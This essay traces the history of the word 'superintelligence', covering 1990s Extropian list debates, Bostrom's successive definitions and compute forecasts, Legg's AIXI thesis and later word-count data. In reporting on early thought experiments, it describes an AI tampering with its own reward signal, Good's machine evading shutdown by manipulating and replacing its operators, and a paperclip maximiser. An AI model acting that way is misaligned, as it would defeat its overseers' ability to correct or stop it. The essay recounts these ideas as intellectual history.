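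Bostrom defined a new word, "autopotent", for a system that has complete power over and knowledge of itself. By complete knowledge he meant a good general understanding of its own architecture, such as a superb future neuroscientist might have. He thought superintelligences would tend to be autopotent, because they could easily learn how they worked and might gain the power to rewire themselves, with our permission or by cunning.

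Suppose people motivate such a system with pain and pleasure, and promise it a reward for solving a hard physics problem. If it ultimately wants the experience of the reward, it can get that much more quickly than by doing physics if it switches on the pleasure directly, at maximum strength and for as long as it likes. It could even put itself into exactly the state it would have been in after solving the problem. Either way, it would lose interest in physics and everything else. Bostrom concluded that "no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist".

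His remedy was to give the system an ultimate goal outside itself. A machine that wants the problem solved, not just to feel or believe that it is, would know that it gains nothing by deceiving itself. Pleasure could still have a role if the machine's external values included a rule against tampering with its own motivation. On 3 February, Hanson (1997) suggested an alternative that he credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The system could want to do what you say and also want to keep wanting it.

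The argument against pure reward is convincing on its own assumptions. The remedy is less complete, since Bostrom did not explain how to give a machine a goal about the world instead of one about its own internal states. Independently of the remedy, he warned against assuming that superintelligences would share human psychology. Many people expected them to be rather spiritual, absorbed in intellectual pursuits for their own sake, but a mind that could attach pleasure to any activity might as well attach it to a useful one. He also argued that once drugs or other technologies let people choose their desires, their higher-order desires, meaning what they want to want, will determine what they want. A long-range forecaster would then need to know the higher-order desires of whoever holds the most power when those technologies arrive.

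"Autopotent" had a modest career. Ten years later *Must know terms for 21st century* (2007) was still crediting it to Bostrom.

### Missing from Sandberg's list

In July 1997 Rick Knight, who was researching a story, asked the list for a glossary of the Singularity. Sandberg (1997) pointed him to the collection on his website and picked out some relevant terms in alphabetical order. His selection includes "exoselves", "infomorph", "now shock" and "autopotent", which Bostrom had coined six months earlier, but not "superintelligence". The surviving copy of the message breaks off after "transcend", but "superintelligence" would have come before that.

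One explanation is that the word was not yet standard. Sandberg had written about "SIs" the previous August, so he knew the word, but he may not have thought of it as the name for the subject. The other is that it was too ordinary to list, since anyone can guess what "superintelligence" means from its parts, unlike "infomorph".

The second explanation has a problem, because the list includes "AI", "bionics" and "nanotechnology", and Knight hardly needed help with "AI". The first explanation has problems too. Sandberg also left out "Powers", a piece of Singularity jargon, so his list was not thorough. His omission is also not independent of More's. The D section of the Transhuman Page's *Word Page*, Sandberg's web glossary, repeats several of More's definitions word for word, so he evidently started from More's list, which did not include "superintelligence". On balance, the word was probably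 familiar to everyone, but no one treated it as a technical term. People collected newly coined words, and this was an old one that had gradually come into use.

### The debates of September 1998

Hanson wanted somebody to examine the Singularity critically. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explained that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings. Thirteen responded. Good, whose 1965 argument had started much of this discussion, was invited but did not respond. Vinge replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the list.

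Bostrom (1998) had posted a definition to the list in August, describing a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Usage still varied. Entropyfoe had written "super intelligences" as two words, and Hal Finney, an *Extropy* contributor, hyphenated "super-intelligence" in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted. Finney was describing a group mind in one of Vinge's novels, made up of people linked by technology.

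On 11 September Finney asked whether the goal of superhuman intelligence was well defined. If each machine designs a better one, the new machine must be better at something besides designing the next, or the improvement is meaningless. IQ tests would do at first, but the machines would soon be too clever for them and would have to write tests for minds better than their own. Speed is easier to measure, since one could ask for a mind that solves in a day what takes Finney a week. But he thought that more intelligent people also understand things more deeply, and he did not see how to judge an ability that one cannot understand.

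He then suggested that the idea of ever-increasing superintelligence might be incoherent. Intelligence may consist of searching through possible solutions, and the number of possibilities in hard problems grows exponentially. Machines might then pass human genius but soon reach a point where ten times the computing power brings only a modest improvement. This is a more specific version of Hanson's earlier doubt about the Powers.

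Yudkowsky replied the next day that "an SI is defined by its capability to remake the world". He added that anyone who could describe one precisely could build it. He didn't think it mattered whether a mind with a brain the size of a planet that only opens doors, like the robot Marvin in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, counted as one.

He had a better answer to the question about measurement. His "seed AI" would improve itself one module at a time instead of designing a successor from scratch, and a module can have a simple test, such as speed, depth of search or whether a new chess module beats Deep Blue. The overall measure would be how well the system redesigned modules, and nobody else would have to judge it. He answered the argument about a ceiling by appealing to quantum computing, which he thought should handle exponential searches. That was too hopeful, because a quantum computer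 can only cut the number of steps in an unstructured search to roughly its square root.

Defining an SI by what it can do to the world avoids arguments about the nature of intelligence and makes "superintelligence" a measure of power. By that standard, a confined mind might not qualify until it was released, and a large enough empire might already qualify.

In a post of 14 September, Doug Bailey tested Bostrom's definition by imagining that a philosopher in Roman times used it to judge some members of the list. They would solve problems by methods he had never seen, and with their laptops they could multiply 90-digit numbers. He might well conclude that they were superintelligences (SIs). Bailey called this "virtual SI" and suspected that real SI would be similar. He thought an SI shut in a room in 1600 with all the physics then available would probably reach general relativity before 1915,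 but humans had reached it too. He was unsure whether an SI could discover anything that people could not eventually discover, and at what point an enhanced human (">HI" in his notation) would become an SI.

Bostrom answered within hours. He adopted Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity, along with the example of a sped-up dog mind, but called the two kinds weak and strong superintelligence. He granted that the line between them was unclear, because if a superintelligence's thinking is computable, people could in principle work through it step by step and do whatever it does, given enough time. But he thought the Roman example confused what psychologists call crystallized intelligence, which depends on your knowledge and concepts, with fluid intelligence, which is closer to raw processing power. A gifted Roman child who grew up today could do whatever we can, so he considered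 our advantage over the Romans mostly crystallized. He thought no amount of education would make one of us the equal of a superintelligence.

Bostrom's reply deals with the case of the philosopher, but only by adding to the definition. The original definition compared performance in various fields, so the Roman was entitled to judge by performance. Bostrom's reply also considered what a mind could learn to do. Within three days Bailey had adopted the labels "weak SI" and "strong SI", and proposed that we could understand a future full of weak SIs but not one full of strong SIs.

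By 1998 Vinge was also using the word himself, for the event that would cause the Singularity. Bostrom had discussed "verticality", a nearly vertical rise in the rate of progress, and Vinge replied that this was just a plausible side effect of "the creation of superintelligence". Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, had expected the reply by 1 September, and by 7 September he was quoting that sentence on the list. He complained that it did not justify Vinge's timing, which fitted into a few years what most people would accept might happen over a billion. Vinge still used his older wording as well, and wrote "superhuman intelligence" when he restated his position to the list on 16 September.

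## From mailing-list word to defined term, 1997 to 2013

The Extropians used the word "superintelligence" for years without defining it, but anyone forecasting its arrival has to explain what would count. Nick Bostrom needed a definition for his paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?", version 1.1 of which is dated 10 December 1997. Bostrom (1997) described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The definition mentions three abilities by name: social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He left open how anyone might build such a mind, suggesting a digital computer, several connected computers or cultured brain tissue as possibilities.

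*How Long Before Superintelligence?* came out in a futures-studies journal the next year (Bostrom, 1998). The revised text also leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious, and it adds a paragraph on why companies do not qualify as one.

### What the definition rules out

Chess programs are a good test, because IBM's Deep Blue had just outplayed the best human brain in one field by beating the world champion in May 1997.

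The definition requires a machine to far surpass the best human brains, so one that only equals a genius does not qualify. Bostrom (2003) pointed out in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Deep Blue was not vastly superior to the best human chess players, so it did not clearly meet the standard even at chess.

"Practically every field" excludes chess programs, however well they play. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass people in all intellectual activities, whereas Bostrom's "practically" allows a few gaps. Because the definition names three abilities, a machine cannot qualify by excelling only in subjects with right answers. A program that beat everyone at chess, algebra and circuit design would still not qualify if it negotiated poorly.

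Because Bostrom did not specify how the mind is built, an enhanced human being could qualify, which Good's word "machine" did not allow. A chess program fails because of what it cannot do, not because it is a program. A company or the scientific community can do things no single person can, but neither qualifies, because Bostrom did not regard them as "intellects" and each is worse than one person at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

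Bostrom did not say in his definition how much smarter "much smarter" is, how to measure the difference, or how people would recognise wisdom far beyond their own. Hal Finney raised nearly the same difficulty on the list in September 1998.

### The forecast

Bostrom set out the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Like Moravec, he estimated the brain's computing power and then asked when computers would match it.

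Bostrom reached his higher estimate by counting the brain's signals. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, each carrying about 100 signals a second of about 5 bits each. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations a second. His lower estimate, 10^14, was Moravec's figure, based on the retina. It is a thousand times smaller because it assumes engineers can replace whole groups of neurons with something more efficient.

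The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Speeds would have to double about six times to reach the lower estimate and sixteen times to reach the higher one. Moore's law, a rule of thumb, says that chips double in speed every eighteen months, but the doubling time had recently been closer to twelve. Bostrom therefore expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines that powerful.

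The later dates are less reliable than they seem, because Bostrom himself thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or past 2012.

For the software, Bostrom proposed imitating the way the brain learns. This would be hopeless if each mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn wiring, but he cited evidence against that. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the cortex is that flexible, neuroscientists may need to find only a few learning rules and a suitable starting structure. His "wild guess" was that this would take fifteen years.

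He was right to prefer systems that learn over projects such as CYC, whose staff had spent more than a decade typing in facts and rules by hand. But he thought backpropagation, a standard method of training neural networks, scaled badly. Engineers now use it to train the world's largest networks.

All this concerns human-level AI. Bostrom gave much less space to the further step to superintelligence and put no date on it. In December 1997 he argued that AIs would help to build better AIs, and that engineers could copy skills from one machine to another. The published version also argues that if engineers double the speed of the hardware, the same AI thinks twice as fast without any new software, and that a few more doublings produce "weak superintelligence".

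He expected people to take that step because every advance would bring profits or military advantages, and he saw no natural stopping point. He guessed that people would build such minds even without a guarantee of safety.

In the December version of the paper that defined "superintelligence", he sometimes called these minds "artilects", a term associated with the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. The published version uses "machines", "AIs" or "superintelligence" in those passages.

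Bostrom reviewed his forecast in a series of postscripts. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, passing his lower estimate for the brain within the period he had given, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. A Swiss project was modelling neurons in such detail that simulating a whole brain would need about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, two hundred times his higher estimate. In March 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%, explaining that by outlining "the case for" it he had not meant to deny that there was a case against.

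### Weak and strong superintelligence

On 5 August 1998 Bostrom posted an FAQ entry headed "What is superintelligence?" to the Extropian list. A superintelligence was now defined as any intellect that "greatly outperforms" the best human brains in practically every field.

The entry divides superintelligence into two kinds. Weak superintelligence is a human-like brain run faster, perhaps after uploading, and strong superintelligence is also better in quality. The distinction and the example of a sped-up dog's brain both come from Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity, though Bostrom wrote only that "sometimes a distinction is made". Bostrom wrote the entry almost six weeks before he used the same labels in his argument with Doug Bailey about the Romans.

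Weak superintelligence fits the new wording better than the old. An ordinary mind running a thousand times faster might easily outperform Einstein, since it could do a thousand years of thinking in one year of his time, but it is not obviously "much smarter" than he was. Bostrom did not give this as his reason for the change.

He also wrote that transhumanists tend to want to become superintelligences themselves, by uploading or by enhancing their brains. This is possible only if the definition ignores how the mind is built. Yet in *What is Transhumanism?*, a general introduction to the movement, Bostrom (1998) limited the word to "any form of artificial intelligence", which leaves out an enhanced biological brain. He revised the essay in 2001, so the narrower wording may date from either year.

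### Later versions of the definition

The FAQ grew into a booklet of more than fifty pages, published by the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had helped to found. "Superintelligence" had its own numbered question, as did cryonics and nanotechnology. Six years earlier, Sandberg had left the word out when he picked terms for a journalist.

In version 2.1, Bostrom (2003) required only "the capacity to radically outperform" the best brains, so a newly built mind could qualify before anyone had taught it anything. He had likewise told Bailey that a mind's potential to learn matters as well as what it already knows. He also noted that people sometimes used "ultraintelligence", a form of Good's term, for the same thing.

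Bostrom's ethics paper of the same year presented the definition to readers outside the movement, in a volume from an institute for systems research and cybernetics. He cited his own 1998 paper for the definition, as a scholar does with an established term. He put quotation marks around "superintelligences" when he meant systems that excel in one domain, and used "general superintelligence" for those not limited to one domain.

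Most of that paper is about motives, which the definition does not mention. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into factories. Such a mind would lack the "general wisdom" in the definition if wisdom includes knowing what is worth wanting. Bostrom's example works if wisdom instead means good judgment about facts, consequences and even ethics, because a mind could know what is right and still not care.

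The 2014 book avoids the problem by not mentioning wisdom. Its main definition, which the online *Superintelligence Reading Group* quotes from page 22, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly all the domains that matter. Wilks (2019), who complained that Bostrom warned of danger without examining AI's methods in detail, quotes another wording from the book.

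| Text | How much better | Than whom | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, December 1997 | "much smarter" | the best human brains | practically every field |
| FAQ entry, August 1998 | "greatly outperforms" | the best human brains | practically every field |
| FAQ 2.1, 2003 | "capacity to radically outperform" | the best human brains | practically every field |
| Ethics paper, 2003 | "vastly outperforms" | the best human brains | practically every field |
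| Book, 2014, page 22 | "greatly exceeds" | humans | virtually all domains of interest |
| Book, 2014, as Wilks quotes it | "greatly outperform" | the best current human minds | many very general cognitive domains |

The wording on page 22 compares the machine with "humans", which could mean typical people. If so, the standard is lower than in Bostrom's earlier versions. The wording that Wilks quotes again compares the machine with the best minds, and it adds "current", so the standard won't rise if people later enhance themselves. It also requires the machine to be better in only "many" domains, where Bostrom used to say practically every field. Chess programs still don't qualify, and Wilks explains that the definition needs many domains because computers have long beaten us at narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess.

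Bostrom also replaced the weak and strong kinds with three. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's notes on that chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence, roughly the old weak kind, does what a person does, only faster. A quality superintelligence, roughly the old strong kind, can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. The third kind, collective superintelligence, is new and consists of many smaller intellects working together. In 1998 Bostrom had refused to count companies as intellects, but under the new scheme an organisation could in principle qualify if it became capable enough.

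The older wording, from 1997, is still in use. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, gives it as the definition. Nerlich used it when she introduced Bostrom's book in 2024, and found it uncredited in a news article from that June.

### Competing terms before the book

Not all other writers on the subject adopted Bostrom's word. The best known of them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, used other language in the titles of *The Age of Spiritual Machines: When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Bostrom's ethics paper cites the 1999 book, along with one by Moravec, for the view that superintelligence may be only decades away, but the citation doesn't show that Kurzweil used the word himself.

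Yudkowsky had defined "an SI" on the list in 1998, but he went on using other terms too. In "Future Shock Levels" (1999), his ranking of how startling people find various technologies, he used "ultraintelligence". In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to work on the safety of smarter-than-human machines. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarised the institute's purpose. It opened with Good's "intelligence explosion" and noted that later authors called it the Singularity. The abstract of Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also uses "intelligence explosion". An abstract is a small sample, though, and his subject there was the process by which machines improve themselves, while "superintelligence" refers to the result.

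The word entered computer science in Shane Legg's doctoral thesis at the University of Lugano, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008). Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote it as two words and used it for something quite different from Bostrom's idea. He was studying AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised. AIXI combines two older theories: a method of prediction that can very rapidly learn any sequence with a computable probability distribution, and decision theory, which the agent uses to choose how to act on its predictions.

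Hutter had proved that AIXI comes to behave optimally in any environment where a general agent can do so, and that no agent can match AIXI in every environment and outperform it in at least one. Legg therefore considered AIXI a theoretical model of a "super intelligent agent".

Bostrom's standard is the best human brains, while Legg's is the best performance that any general agent could achieve. Mathematicians can prove things about Legg's standard without settling what wisdom is. But AIXI requires infinite computing power, so nobody can build it.

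Philosophers came to the subject mainly through the word "singularity". In his 2010 article, Chalmers asked what happens when machines become more intelligent than humans. He quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and noted that people now often called the intelligence explosion "the singularity". His own label for AI far above the human level was "AI++". In a later reply to 26 commentaries, he described the singularity as a rapid increase "to superintelligence" and, evidently for readers who might not know the term, explained in brackets that this meant intelligence far beyond human levels.

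Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book, named two earlier works for comparison: the 2012 essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), a journalist's account of the dangers of AI. Neither title contains "superintelligence", but Barrat used the abbreviation "ASI", for artificial superintelligence.

### Rewriting Good in the newer word

At the Singularity Institute, however, the word was becoming the usual one. In March 2012 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), published a timeline of early ideas about AI risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He wrote a heading for each entry and usually put a quotation under it. The headings for 1959, 1966, 1970, 1974 and 1982 contain the phrase "machine superintelligence", but none of the quotations under them do.

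The entries for Good show the substitution best. He wrote "ultraintelligent machine" in both 1970 and 1982, and Muehlhauser changed it to "superintelligence" in his headings. In 1970 Good argued that people could not rely on switching off the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. In 1982 he suggested building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems that stand in the way of designing an ethical one.

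The change does little harm in those two entries, because Good's definition and Bostrom's set nearly the same standard. It is more misleading for 1959, because the passage from that year describes only a machine "good enough" to design a better one. Good expected an explosion to follow, but the machine that starts it could be well short of superintelligence. Anyone who dated the word from the headings would also place it in Good's writing decades too early.

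By May 2013 Muehlhauser had added a placeholder to the discussion so he could link to Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence*. People interested in AI risk were citing the book more than a year before it was published.

### Word counts

Nerlich found that use of "superintelligence" stayed low until around 2014 and then rose sharply in Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a word appears in a large collection of scanned books. Newspaper coverage in the Nexis database also began to increase around 2014, and it rose very steeply from about 2022.

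The blog post *Superintelligence, WTF* (2025) reports the same rise in books and looks at what came before it. The oldest book the search found was Azamat Abdoullaev's *Artificial Superintelligence* (1999). Moravec and Vinge had both used the word in print in 1993, so the search results are incomplete. Another early hit, from 2000, is an index entry for "Laplace's superintelligence", the imaginary being, usually called Laplace's demon, that knows the position and momentum of every particle and can calculate the whole past and future from them. The entry counts towards the total even though it is unrelated to forecasts about AI.

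A search for the single word also misses Legg's "super intelligence", the Extropians' "SI" and Chalmers's "AI++". After 2014, every citation of Bostrom's book by title adds to the count, even if the citing author never otherwise uses the word. Internet search data are no easier to interpret. Nerlich found that the biggest jump on Google Trends came in 2020, with the release of a film called *Superintelligence*.
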